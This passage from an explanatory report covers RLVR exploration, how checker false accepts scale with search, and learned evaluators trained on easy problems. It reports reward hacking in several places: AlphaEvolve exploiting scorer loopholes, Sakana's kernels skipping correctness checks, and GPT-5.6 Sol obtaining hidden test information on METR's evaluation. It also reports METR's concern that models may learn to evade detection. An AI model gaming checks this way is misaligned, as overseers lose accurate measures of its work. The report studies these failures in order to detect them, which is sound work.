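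DELTA's own test of new strategies is questionable. It used starting positions that make the ball repeat its path exactly. A person could notice the repetition and predict the ball's position without simulating it, but an accurate general simulator should also get the answer right. The model's failures may come from numerical errors or unusual collisions.

### Help for problems with no initial successes

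Partial credit needs a checker that can score an incomplete solution, which is easy for a program with many tests but not for a proof. Another option is to show the model solved examples. In *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning*, Agashe, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026) put two worked examples in front of half the problems at the start of training, then steadily reduced that share to zero by the end.

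They tested this on Q, a language for financial databases that reads from right to left and rarely appears in public code. The model had already trained on Q text but solved none of the 136 test problems. Showing it examples without any further training brought the success rate to 0.4%. Ordinary RLVR, with partial credit for passing some tests, reached 5.0%, and RLVR with the fading examples reached 26.3%. Ordinary RLVR mostly taught the model to write valid Q. Its code was valid 89% of the time, against 81% for the version with examples, but that valid code was much less likely to solve the problem.

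The examples did not always help. With a different training algorithm, success on a matrix puzzle fell from 8.7% to 1.7%, while success at sorting words rose from 20% to 67%.

Whether this counts as discovery depends on what the examples show. The Q examples were solutions to other problems on the same topic, so they showed the model how to use the language and perhaps the general approach. In the puzzle tasks, a stronger model, GPT-5.2, had written out the reasoning step by step, and a model that succeeds after reading it has been taught the strategy. Such examples help only when someone can already solve similar problems.

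Experiments with DELTA tested two ways to make better use of early successes. In one, the researchers saved correct programs and added up to three of them to later groups of attempts at the same puzzle. In the other, they also showed the model which tests its program had failed and let it continue. Both made the sudden improvement happen earlier, but reusing saved programs slowed the final stage of learning, and feedback made training less stable. The model sometimes repeated its original mistake even after seeing the feedback.

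RLVR might also explore better if the model could deliberately choose between strategies. Altabaa and Lafferty (2026), in *Uncovering Latent Reasoning Strategies in Language Models*, split a model into one part that picks a strategy and another that writes a solution using it. On algorithmic tasks with several known solutions, they found that the original model's internal activity already contained information about which strategy it would use. Training could in principle use this information to make the model try its rarer strategies more often, but they leave that for future work. This would help most with strategies the model already has but seldom uses.

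### What counts as reachable

Part of the dispute is about what "reachable" means. A language model gives every possible text some probability above zero, so with unlimited attempts the base model would eventually write every correct proof. If that counts as reachable, no kind of training, including RLVR, can make anything newly reachable. Yue and colleagues avoid this problem by limiting k, the number of attempts per problem, to what they consider realistic, at most 1,024.

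Suppose a base model finds a certain strategy once in a million attempts and RLVR raises this to one in two. A sceptic can say that the base model already had the strategy, and an optimist can reply that nobody would have seen it in 1,024 attempts. They disagree only about how many attempts to allow. FunSearch used millions of samples on a single problem, so a limit of 1,024 is low for a serious search, although it is high for someone who wants help with homework.

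DELTA's finding of zero successes has the same ambiguity. It rules out that the starting model often writes correct programs, but the model might still write them rarely. If it wrote one in 10,000 attempts on average, 128 attempts at each of 100 puzzles would still produce no successes about 28% of the time.

Making known steps more likely can also produce solutions that are new in practice. In the earlier example with six steps, raising the chance of each step from one in 100 to one in 10 makes a hopeless search feasible. The base model could already produce each step, but it had almost no chance of producing all six in one attempt. For most purposes, being able to find the solution matters more than whether the base model gave it some tiny probability.

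The disagreement about whether training narrows what a model can solve is more about evidence. Yue and colleagues used all-or-nothing rewards on problems of mixed difficulty, many of which the base model could already solve sometimes. Under those conditions, an algorithm gets most of its reward by making the model more reliable, and rare solutions may disappear in the process. In DELTA, Sun and colleagues used puzzles the model could not solve and gave partial credit to help it reach its first successes. Both results can be right, and Sun and colleagues say that RLVR can sharpen old skills or teach new ones depending on the setup.

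Neither study gives much evidence that training on easy problems will produce new strategies for hard ones. DELTA's breakthrough came from training on the target family of problems itself, with a checker that could score failed attempts. In both benchmarks, models trained on one kind of problem still scored near zero on another kind that needed a different idea.

For search against a checker, Yue's results support TTT-Discover's approach of training for the best attempt instead of the average one, since a search may do better when the model's attempts are more varied.

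### From small open models to the systems of late 2026

These training experiments all used open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, most released in 2024 or 2025. An OMEGA training run took about 12 hours on 32 processors. Systems such as the one that improved the bound on the zeros of the zeta function have had far more training, can run code and criticise their own work, and may spend days on a problem. Yue and colleagues suggested that more training and repeated interaction with an environment might overcome the limits they found.

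GRPO gets no signal from a group of identical failures, regardless of model size, and a large model will also have problems that it never solves. However, small models' scores probably do not carry over to large models. A small model's failure to combine common divisors with polynomials is very weak evidence about a system that combined Montgomery's methods with Bombieri's to get a result specialists had missed.

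The frontier results do not settle the dispute in favour of RLVR either. Claude's success with the zeta function could come from RLVR, from papers in its pretraining data, or from dozens of copies testing and criticising ideas for a day and a half. To separate these explanations, someone would have to give the base model the same tools and a very large number of attempts at the same problem. Developers of the leading closed systems generally do not release their base models, so outsiders cannot run that comparison.

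## When the checker accepts wrong answers

Every system described so far keeps the solutions its checker accepts, including any wrong ones. A larger search is more likely to find a wrong solution that the checker accepts.

Suppose one candidate in a million solves a problem, while one in 10,000 is wrong but passes. A million candidates will contain, on average, one correct solution and 100 wrong answers that pass, so about 99% of what passes is wrong. A billion candidates will contain about 1,000 correct solutions and 100,000 wrong answers that pass, so the share that is wrong stays the same.

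If p is the chance that a candidate is correct and q is the chance that it is a false accept, the share of passing candidates that are correct is

p / (p + q)

as long as the checker never rejects a correct one. The number of candidates does not appear in the formula. It does affect whether anyone runs into the flaw. In a search of 100 attempts, there is only about a 1% chance that anything passes at all, but a million attempts will almost certainly turn up false accepts. A search that learns from its results then makes things worse. About 100 of every 101 rewarded attempts are wrong, so training mostly teaches the system to produce more false accepts.

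On an easier problem, where one candidate in ten was correct, 99.9% of the candidates that passed the same checker would be right. A developer who tests a checker on easy problems can therefore badly overrate it for hard ones. To make 99% of the passing candidates correct on the hard problem, the developer would have to cut the false-accept rate to about one in 100 million.

### Sampling until something passes

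Programmers often check code with unit tests, which run a program on chosen inputs and compare its output with the expected output. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) notes that such tests are less comprehensive than proof checkers. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) studied models that keep writing programs until one passes the tests. On two programming benchmarks with limited tests, weaker models produced more wrong programs that passed, so no number of attempts would let them match the single-attempt accuracy of a strong enough model. When the researchers accounted for the harm done by wrong programs, the best number of attempts was often below ten.

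The best number of attempts can be so low when problems vary in difficulty. Imagine 100 problems that a model solves in half of its attempts and 100 that it cannot solve at all, with tests that wrongly pass one attempt in 100. The system submits the first program that passes. With up to five attempts per problem, it submits about 95 correct programs and 7 wrong ones. With up to 100 attempts, it submits about 98 correct programs and 65 wrong ones. Most of the easy problems have a passing program within the first few attempts, so the extra attempts go almost entirely to problems the model cannot solve, where any program that passes is wrong.

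The false-accept rate may rise with difficulty. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared automatic and human marking of mathematics. The gap between them persisted as the number of samples grew, and false positives were more common on harder benchmarks.

### Loopholes in AlphaEvolve's scorers

Georgiev and colleagues describe several loopholes that AlphaEvolve exploited in their 67 problems. It improved 23 results and matched 36, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). The first problem the team tried asked for a function whose overlap with shifted copies of itself is large relative to the square of its area. AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and it always ended up with a highly irregular one that exploited the scorer's numerical integration to get an impossibly high score.

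Numerical integration estimates an area from a function's height at a limited number of points. If the function is close to zero at those points and large between them, the estimate will be far too small, and a score that divides by the area will be far too high. The researchers would now allow only step functions with steps of a fixed width, whose areas a program can add up. They did not return to this problem, but the restriction worked well on closely related ones.

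Another loophole arose in the problem of finding the smallest share of all possible triangles that a large network of points and links can contain, given its share of all possible links. Mathematicians had already proved the answer. AlphaEvolve had to produce 100 networks, each plotted as one point on a chart of triangle share against link share. The scorer joined neighbouring points on the chart with straight lines and rewarded a small area underneath.

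The true curve bulges upwards between its corners, so a straight line between two valid points can pass below it. A network with half of all possible links can avoid triangles, and one with two-thirds of them needs at least 22.2% of all possible triangles. Halfway between, the straight line gives 11.1%, but the real minimum is 11.9%. AlphaEvolve chose points whose connecting lines cut off as much of these bulges as possible, and its area came out smaller than the proven minimum.

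The researchers then changed the scoring to use only limits that can be proved from the networks. A network's share of triangles is an upper limit on the minimum for every lower share of links. The minimum also rises at most three times as fast as the share of links. In the example, these two rules give a limit of 22.2% at the halfway point. This is above the true minimum, but limits set this way can never fall below it. AlphaEvolve could now lower its score only by finding better networks, and its results converged on the correct curve.

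Sometimes the researchers closed a loophole in advance. One problem asks how many infinitely long cylinders of the same width can all touch one another. A search can exploit numerical errors by making the cylinders nearly parallel, so the scorer required all contacts to lie inside a box 100 units wide. AlphaEvolve then found seven touching cylinders with a total error of about 10⁻²³, but never got the error for eight below 0.003. Mathematicians had already proved that seven is possible, so the result for seven served as a check on the scorer.

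In an experiment with a less reliable scorer, AlphaEvolve's programs had to identify a hidden formula by questioning a cheap language model that had been given it. The model sometimes revealed the formula, and the highest-scoring programs were those that got it to do so fastest. The researchers then limited the model to yes-or-no answers, which stopped the leak, but many of the answers were still wrong.

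A search can exploit a checker's errors without any intention to cheat. In *Math discovery at scale*, Terence Tao describes AlphaEvolve as a variant of traditional optimisation tools, which look for the highest or lowest value of a given score. An optimiser has no separate information about what its users wanted the score to measure.

### The AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025 the company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which used language models and evolutionary search to write faster kernels. These kernels are small programs that run on a graphics processor, unrelated to the kernel that checks Lean proofs. The company claimed that its kernels ran 10 to 100 times faster than ordinary code in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library (*Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, 2025).

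Outside users soon found problems. One measured a threefold slowdown, according to *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model*. The newsletter Import AI (2025) recounts that another examined the kernels, and that the cause turned out to be a memory flaw in the evaluation code. In a number of cases, the flaw let the system skip the check for correct output, and a kernel that doesn't have to give the right answer can be extremely fast. Sakana acknowledged the flaw, said the system could also find other exploits in the benchmark's tasks, and strengthened its tests.

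Hundredfold speed-ups over code that engineers have already optimised are probably very rare, so even a small gap in the tests could account for most apparent speed-ups of that size. The revised version of Sakana's work, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025), tests each kernel with several starting states and kinds of input. It also tests both the calculation that produces a neural network's output and the one used to adjust the network during training.

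*Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026) takes a different precaution. Its AI agents can change only the kernel, while the test code, data and reference versions stay fixed. This prevents an agent from improving its score by rewriting the test, but it doesn't repair existing flaws in the test, like the one behind the AI CUDA Engineer's main exploit.

### METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

Evaluators who find false accepts still have to decide how to count them. In June 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The test has over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*.

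METR defines cheating as improving a result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. Sometimes the model obtained information about hidden tests or the expected answer instead of solving the task. METR's estimate depends heavily on how it treats the cheating attempts.

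| Cheating attempts count as | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

Counting cheating attempts as failures may underestimate the model, which might have solved some of those tasks honestly, while counting them as successes credits it with work it did not do. Excluding them removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the upper end of the interval is more than five years of full-time work.

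METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. Based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend, it judged that the model was not far beyond the state of the art, which would be hard to reconcile with the highest figure. METR also thinks the wording of a task and its instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the cheating rate reflects the test as well as the model.

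### Exact arithmetic and independent checkers

Computers usually store numbers in floating point, which keeps a limited number of digits and rounds off the rest. A large search can find candidates whose rounding errors happen to improve the score. Exact arithmetic with whole numbers and fractions removes this loophole, but it is slower, and a search may need millions of checks. For one problem from Fourier analysis, Georgiev and colleagues compared a fast floating-point scorer, which they call leaky, with a slower, more reliable one that used fractions.

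One compromise is to search with the fast scorer and recheck the winners with the exact one. This protects the final result, but the search can still waste all its compute on candidates that the exact scorer rejects.

Exact checking can also exclude good solutions. In a problem about points and lines, floating-point arithmetic could not reliably distinguish a point on a line from one just beside it. The researchers therefore allowed only points with whole-number coordinates and lines with rational slopes and intercepts. Some arrangements cannot exist under these restrictions, so AlphaEvolve could not find them.

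Rigorous checking lowered the result only slightly in another problem, which is to find the largest solid object that can pass through a corridor with two turns in different directions. Standard geometry software accumulated errors over thousands of small movements, so the researchers wrote code that counted only the parts of the object that certainly stayed inside the corridor. This code guarantees a volume of at least 1.81 for AlphaEvolve's object, compared with a best estimate of 1.84. Both figures are above the estimated 1.77 for the better of two earlier candidates.

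A second checker can help a great deal if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. In the earlier problem, one candidate in a million is a true solution. If each checker passes one wrong candidate in 10,000, and their mistakes are independent, only one wrong candidate in 100 million passes both, so 99% of the candidates that pass both are correct. But if a tenth of the first checker's false accepts also pass the second, perhaps because the same team wrote both and overlooked the same case, ten false accepts remain for every true solution, and about 91% of the candidates that pass both are wrong.

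### Hidden tests and the problem statement

Hidden tests can reveal a solution that works only on the cases the visible tests cover. In a problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaEvolve had to cover an n×n grid with as few rectangular tiles as possible, leaving one empty square in every row and column. The researchers scored its programs only on grids where n was a perfect square, such as 36 or 2,025. One program was optimal for all of these grids but inconsistent at other sizes. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* uses a similar idea on a larger scale, judging programs on real tasks hidden from the agents that write them.

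Such tests help only while they stay hidden, and METR's evaluation shows that they may not. They also become less useful through ordinary use, because a developer who compares 1,000 versions of a program on the hidden tests and keeps the best has made those tests part of the search.

Adding tests doesn't help if the tests check for the wrong thing. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark that measures how often models exploit programming tests, contains nine problems whose tests go beyond or contradict the written task. One kind of error is a test that requires a zero where the task specifies positive whole numbers. Models exploited the tests much more often on these nine problems. If honest solutions almost always fail, nearly every solution that passes is a false accept, however good the model is.

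Only someone who understands the purpose of a task can find this kind of error, so experts reviewed the Lean statement of the Riemann hypothesis. *Hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them* reports that models exploited the evaluation even in clear, realistic software tasks that were difficult but possible.

A reviewer also has to ask whether the score measures what people care about. Davis (2025), in *Some comments on AlphaEvolve*, raised this question about AlphaEvolve's original 48-multiplication scheme for 4×4 matrices. Multiplying two complex numbers takes three ordinary multiplications, so he calculated that the scheme would need between 50 and 144 multiplications for matrices of ordinary numbers, more than Strassen's 49. The count of 48 was correct, but it didn't establish a practical improvement. The later version with fractions removed this particular objection.

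### Telling a discovery from an exploit

An overseer who sees only the score cannot tell a new strategy from a loophole. Both can make the score jump suddenly, and both can look strange to an expert. Rejecting every strange result would discard moves like AlphaGo's move 37, but a high score isn't enough reason to accept one, since kernels have scored well without doing the required computation.

When a proven limit exists, a score that beats it is very strong evidence that the checker is wrong. Georgiev and colleagues knew their triangle scorer was wrong because it gave a network a better score than a theorem allows. Hardware sets similar limits for kernels, and *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026) cites a benchmark that measures kernels against them. If a graphics processor can read 1,000 gigabytes a second from memory, a kernel that must read 10 gigabytes needs at least a hundredth of a second. A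 faster time means the kernel skipped some of the work or the clock was wrong.

A conflict with what experts merely believe is much weaker evidence. Georgiev and colleagues studied polynomials of degree 5 whose zeros add up to zero, and compared the zeros with the critical points, where the slope is zero. They wanted the smallest number α such that the fourth powers of the critical points' sizes never add up to more than α times the same sum for the zeros. They believed that α was 0.6, but the polynomials AlphaEvolve found only ruled out values below about 0.543.

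This could have meant a weak search or a faulty scorer, so the researchers looked at the polynomials AlphaEvolve had used. For degree 5, the pattern gives the zeros 2, 2, 2, −3 and −3, with critical points at 2, 2, −3 and −1. The fourth powers of the zeros add up to 210 and those of the critical points to 114, a ratio of about 0.543. The researchers' figure of 0.6 was wrong because it assumed five real zeros of equal size, and five such numbers cannot add up to zero unless they are all zero. A mathematician named Tang later proved that the lower value is correct.

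Even a genuine result can mislead people about what it implies. On a problem about sums and products in finite number systems, AlphaEvolve found sets that slightly beat a long-standing bound when the system had about a billion elements. The researchers' analysis suggested that the advantage came from features that stop mattering at larger sizes. A score at one size could not have shown whether the advantage would last, because that depends on why the construction works.

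For code, a quick first step is to repeat the measurement. Lucas Beyer, a researcher at OpenAI, said Sakana should have stopped to think when two benchmark runs gave wildly different results. Reading the solution gives more information but takes longer. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results* lists abnormally high scores, classifiers and language-model judges as ways to find suspicious cases. An abnormal score is only a reason to look closer, since a real breakthrough would also produce one. A language-model judge can check whether the program does the intended work, but it can also make mistakes.

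Knowing how much searching produced a result also helps readers judge it. Davis asked AlphaEvolve's developers to publish the problems on which the system failed, the number of attempts, and the human time and computing power used. Unless the checker is exact, an impressive score from ten attempts is better evidence than the same score picked from ten million.

A lack of detected exploits is hard to interpret. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating was easy to see, because this suggested developers would also notice more dangerous behaviour. If later models appear to cheat much less, METR would worry that they had learned to avoid detection. It says ordinary pre-release testing cannot rule this out, because that would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

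## Evaluators trained on easy problems and used to search hard ones

Developers can repair a faulty checker once they notice the fault, but many problems, such as writing a well-argued essay or a sensible research plan, have no automatic checker. A search on these problems needs a learned evaluator. People can reliably grade answers only to the easier problems, so the evaluator has to learn from those and then guide a search on harder ones. The search therefore depends on the evaluator, as well as the solver, generalizing from easy problems to hard ones.

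### Training a judge on the easier levels

The founding experiment is the 2024 study of easy-to-hard generalisation by Sun and colleagues, a different group from the one behind OMEGA and DELTA. They used MATH, a collection of 12,500 competition problems in five difficulty levels, and supplied solutions only for levels 1 to 3. The 500 test problems came from all five levels.

The researchers trained Llemma, an open mathematics model, to imitate the easy solutions, then trained evaluators on the same levels. An outcome evaluator predicts whether a solution's final answer is right, and a process evaluator predicts whether each line is right. The supervision was partly simulated, because GPT-4 or ChatGPT wrote the worked solutions. In one of the two datasets, people labelled the individual steps.

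At test time, the generator writes many solutions to a hard question and the evaluator scores them. Suppose six of ten attempts give the answer 20 and score 0.2 each, three give 35 and score 0.9 each, and one gives 50 and scores 0.5. A majority vote picks 20. Weighted voting adds up the scores for each answer and picks 35, which totals 2.7, compared with 1.2 for 20 and 0.5 for 50. A process evaluator scores each step of a solution, and the product of those scores is the score for the whole solution. Three steps that score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 give about 0.16, so a single doubtful step can give the whole solution a low score.

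Weighted voting consistently beat majority voting, by a larger margin on the hard levels. With 1,024 attempts per problem, the 34-billion-parameter model reached 52.5% on the whole test set, compared with 46.0% for the same kind of model with a majority vote over 256 attempts. Part of that gap may come from the extra attempts. Picking the single highest-scoring solution worked less well than weighted voting. Sun and colleagues suspect this is because it exploits the evaluator's mistakes.

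The process evaluator also served as a reward for reinforcement learning. These are the results for a 7-billion-parameter model that answers each question once.

| Training | Levels 1–3 | Levels 4–5 | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of easy solutions | 28.2% | 12.2% | 19.8% |
| Then reinforcement learning on easy questions, with their answers | 42.0% | 14.1% | 27.4% |
| Or on all questions, with easy answers and the evaluator | 45.4% | 14.9% | 29.4% |
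| Or on all questions, with all the answers | 42.0% | 10.7% | 25.6% |

The evaluator-trained model solved 48 more of the 500 problems than the model trained only by imitation. The percentages imply that about 262 of the 500 were hard, so only seven of the extra 48 came from the hard levels, which had no supervision. When training started from ChatGPT's solutions instead, the best score on hard problems rose from 14.9% to 16.0%, a gain of about three problems. With a different training algorithm, adding hard questions that only the evaluator could mark lowered that score from 16.0% to 10.7%.

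In the last row of the table, a reward based on the true answers to the hard questions produced a worse model than the learned evaluator did. Sun and colleagues conclude that scoring each step is more useful on hard problems than scoring the answer. That seems plausible, since a model that is right an eighth of the time is rarely rewarded when only its answers are scored. But the team chose when to stop each training run by checking accuracy on another 500 problems from all five levels, so answers to hard problems had a small influence on every run.

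A similar experiment with code gives a rough measure of how often an evaluator finds a correct program when one is available. The models and evaluators were trained on introductory programming problems, and the evaluator then picked one of 16 attempts at each test problem. Of 100 introductory problems, about 44 had at least one fully correct attempt, and the 34-billion-parameter evaluator picked a correct one for 30. About eight competition problems had a correct attempt, and it picked one for three. Its success rate on problems with a correct attempt therefore fell from about 68% to 38%. However, very few competition problems had a correct attempt, and a smaller evaluator's rate was about half at both levels.

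### Why judging might transfer better than solving

Solving a problem requires finding every step, while evaluating a solution only requires detecting wrong steps. The steps in a longer problem of a known kind look much like those in easier problems, so an evaluator that has learned to detect algebra errors at level 2 can also detect them at level 5, even if it could not produce the whole solution.

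The outcome evaluators provide some support for this explanation. Although they were trained only on whether final answers were right, their outputs matched the process evaluator's more closely than they matched the answer labels. They had apparently learned to detect bad steps, which is easier than working out the answer internally and comparing. An evaluator also doesn't need to be very accurate to be useful, as long as it tends to score correct solutions above wrong ones. In Sun's experiments, a 7-billion-parameter evaluator improved the results of a generator almost five times its size.

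Judging and solving also seem to be partly separate skills. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained some models only to solve mathematics problems and others only to judge their own solutions. They then tested how often each model correctly judged another model's solutions.

| Model size | Before training | After training to solve | After training to judge |
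|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3 billion | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7 billion | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Training on solving problems did little or nothing to improve judging in the two smaller models, but training on judging made all three models about as good at solving as direct practice did. An evaluator therefore may not keep up as the solver improves, and it may need its own training. Chen and colleagues used known answers to train the judges and discarded any question on which every attempt failed, so the judges never practised on problems the solver had no success on.

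The argument about steps applies less well to new strategies. For example, the substitution x = t − 2/t solves the quintic equation from the start. After the substitution, every line is ordinary algebra, and a judge trained on cubics could reasonably follow it and approve the finished solution. But a judge that guides a search has to score partial solutions too. The substitution at first makes the equation look more complicated, and nothing in the easy problems indicates that this is progress. If the judge gives it a low score, the search ends the attempt before there is a finished solution to check.

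### Two measures of transfer

Two other papers from about the same time proposed ways to measure transfer. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, compared three versions of a model on hard questions. One had seen easy examples with answers, one had seen hard examples, and one had seen none. They define the supervision gap recovered as

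SGR = (Easy − None) / (Hard − None)

where each term is that version's accuracy on the hard questions. If the model scores 40% with no examples, 60% with hard ones and 56% with easy ones, easy supervision recovers 16/20, or 80%, of the gap. On school and college science, general-knowledge trivia and arithmetic word problems, the figure was usually between 70% and 100%.

A recovery of 100% means easy examples were as useful as hard ones, which can be true even if the model solves few hard problems. Hase and colleagues think the easy examples bring out knowledge the model already has from pretraining. One of their methods supports this, because it left the language model unchanged and fitted only a simple linear formula to its internal activity. But if the model does not already know a strategy, and hard examples don't help it find the strategy either, the denominator of the fraction is close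 to zero and the measure is meaningless.

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), researchers at OpenAI studied unreliable supervision. They trained a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and then trained a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included. Their measure, the performance gap recovered, is

PGR = (Student − Supervisor) / (Ceiling − Supervisor)

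The ceiling is the large model's score after training on correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student scores 70% and the ceiling is 80%, the performance gap recovered (PGR) is one half. A student that only copied its supervisor, including the errors, would have a PGR of zero.

The method applies to learned evaluators because an evaluator trained on easy problems is an unreliable supervisor when it marks hard ones. Results varied widely by task. On standard language tasks, a GPT-4 model trained on labels from a GPT-2-level supervisor typically recovered about half the gap. Adding a term to the training objective that rewarded the student for being confident in its own answers, even when they contradicted the labels, raised this to nearly 80%. On chess puzzles, recovery was close to zero with the smallest supervisors and above 40% when supervisor and student were close in size.

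Reward models, which are trained to predict which of several replies people will prefer, gained least from weak supervision. Their recovery was usually about 10% and almost never above 20%. This is discouraging for search without an exact checker, because such search relies on learned evaluators like these.

Burns and colleagues warn that even their good results may be too optimistic. The large models had been trained on a great deal of text by people who could do these tasks well, so the weak labels only had to bring out an existing ability. Superhuman knowledge may be harder to bring out, since no human text demonstrates it. A later theoretical paper, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), finds that the main limits come from the weak supervisor and the training objective. The supervisor has to generalise well and be well calibrated, and training has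 to stop before the student fits the supervisor's errors.

### Larger gaps in difficulty

Hase and colleagues had noticed earlier that transfer may start to decline when the gap between training and test problems is large. Kordi and colleagues sorted problems into ten difficulty bands using the results of thousands of language models, and found a clearer decline. On a broad test of academic knowledge, a model trained on the easiest band did well on the neighbouring bands, but its performance fell quickly in the harder half. When the gap was large, training sometimes made models less accurate.

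They think earlier studies overestimated transfer by relying on human labels of difficulty. Many problems that people call hard are easy for models, so a model can do well on a set of them without transferring very far. In MATH, for example, the number of steps in a solution was almost uncorrelated with how hard the problem was for models.

These experiments tested solvers trained by imitation, so they don't refute Sun's claim that evaluators transfer better. But Sun's evaluators only had to transfer from level 3 to levels 4 and 5 of one collection of school competition problems. That gap is small compared with the one between work people can mark and work they cannot, and no result here shows an evaluator staying reliable across the larger gap.

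### How evaluators treat unfamiliar solutions

A learned evaluator can reject a correct solution because the method is unfamiliar, or accept a wrong one because it reads like a good solution. False rejections are harder to notice. A wrongly accepted answer appears among the results, where a person may catch it, but the search discards a rejected solution and nobody has a reason to look for it.

Language models make both kinds of error when they judge mathematics. *SLMJury* (2026) tested small models as judges and found that 60–65% of the errors from its three best judges were false accepts. Many of the false rejections were on competition mathematics, where the judges occasionally marked correct solutions wrong for using uncommon notation or a non-standard derivation.

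*QEDBENCH* (2026) compares human and AI marking of university-level proofs. Some of its questions asked for a proof of a false statement. When a strong solver noticed this and gave a counterexample, AI judges took marks off for not following the instructions. On one algebra problem, other solvers "proved" the false statement by claiming that polynomials in two variables form a principal ideal domain, which would mean that every ideal consists of the multiples of a single element. The polynomials in x and y with no constant term form an ideal that has no such element, because only constants divide both x and y. The human markers gave these proofs 0, while nearly every frontier AI judge gave them 0.9 out of 1.

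The QEDBENCH judges may have been reacting to the wording of the question instead of the method. The *SLMJury* finding is more relevant, but it describes occasional cases without giving a rate. A direct test would train an evaluator on solutions that use one method, then have it judge correct and incorrect solutions that use another method and are equally long and polished. None of the studies described here does that, so we don't know how large the problem is for new strategies.

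*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) provides better evidence about what happens when a model trains on the verdicts of a biased judge. Yue and Vance trained models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". An answer scored 1 if the judge accepted it and 0 if not, while "I don't know" always scored 0.5. To teach the models to abstain, the researchers made their judges strict, and one judge accepted only answers it rated more than 98% likely to be correct.

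This judge gave slightly lower probabilities to answers about countries that no longer exist. It rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic because it gave the answer only a 96% chance of being right. Among the 750 training questions, the model correctly answered 12 about the capitals of former states, and the judge rejected 11 of those answers. After training, on questions not used in training, the model refused to name 98% of the capitals of former states that it had named correctly before. It still named the capitals of present-day countries.

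To confirm the cause, Yue and Vance copied a more lenient judge's verdicts and changed only the 12 about former capitals. The model refused 5% of the unseen former capitals when all 12 were accepted and 90% when all 12 were rejected. The researchers also asked the strict judges about the unseen capitals and found that the model had become more extreme than its judges, refusing between 62% and 95% of the capitals its own judge accepted.

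If this carries over from facts to methods, an evaluator's mild doubt about an unusual technique could remove that technique almost entirely. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a problem, and the evaluator accepts eight routine solutions that are wrong and rejects an unusual one that is right. The RLVR update would then make the routine approach more likely and the unusual one less likely. But methods may behave differently from facts, and these models could easily drop a whole category by saying "I don't know".

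The usual safeguards did not reveal or prevent the loss. Overall accuracy and refusal rate looked the same as in models trained with equally strict random rejections. A majority vote of five judges also removed most of the category, because the judges tended to reject the same examples. Evaluators trained on the same human solutions would probably also tend to reject the same unfamiliar methods.

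By contrast, training passed on little of the judges' knowledge. Even when the judges had the right answers, it improved only about one answer in 100 on new questions. Yue and Vance explain that a reward can only select among answers the model already gives, and that the judge is not used when the model answers a new question. This supports keeping the evaluator in the search, as Sun's voting experiments did, instead of relying on training to pass on its judgement.

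When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", the model correctly named 94% of the capitals it had refused to name, so it had not lost the information. They also found that a model could be trained without a judge by rewarding the most common answer among its own samples. This worked about as well as using an answer key on these questions, but it is poorly suited to finding new strategies, which start out in the minority.

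### From checkable tasks to uncheckable ones

Another way to improve a model on tasks that have no checker is to train it on tasks that have one and hope the improvement carries over. A model that learns to reason carefully about mathematics might also reason more carefully about law or research design. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) tested this with more than 20 open models that did very well on recent mathematics benchmarks. It measured them on other reasoning tasks, such as coding, science questions and planning, and on tasks that need little reasoning, such as conversation and following instructions. The gains carried over to other areas in some of the models but not in others.

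This shows that carry-over is possible but not automatic. It is only partial evidence about work that programs can't check, since they can mark code and many science questions. Carrying over a habit of careful reasoning is also different from carrying over a strategy, because a model might check its work more thoroughly in every subject and still never think of a method that a particular problem needs.

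Some researchers instead try to build a reward for the uncheckable task itself. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) describes an approach by Gunjal and colleagues in which a strong language model writes a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer, and a language model then marks each attempt against it. This replaces one vague judgement with several more specific ones, but the rubric's writer must anticipate what a good answer looks like. If the rubric lists the steps of the expected method, an answer that reaches the goal another way will score badly. A rubric that requires only a sound argument favours no method, but it leaves the judge with the original hard question of whether the argument is sound.

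Cai and colleagues use expert answers directly to train one language model in two roles, solver and critic. The solver reasons about a question and writes an answer. The critic compares that answer with an expert's and either picks out the expert's or declares a tie. The critic earns a reward for identifying the expert's answer, the solver earns one when the critic picks the solver's answer instead, and each earns a partial reward for a tie. As the solver's answers get closer to the expert's, the critic has to find subtler differences.

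Compared with other methods that use no checker, this method raised accuracy by 13.7 points on an arithmetic puzzle and 8.2 points on a broad set of mathematics problems. On the puzzle, it nearly matched reinforcement learning with an exact checker. In poetry writing, it raised the model's win rate against expert poems by 19.1 points, but GPT-5 judged the poems, so that figure depends on another learned evaluator.

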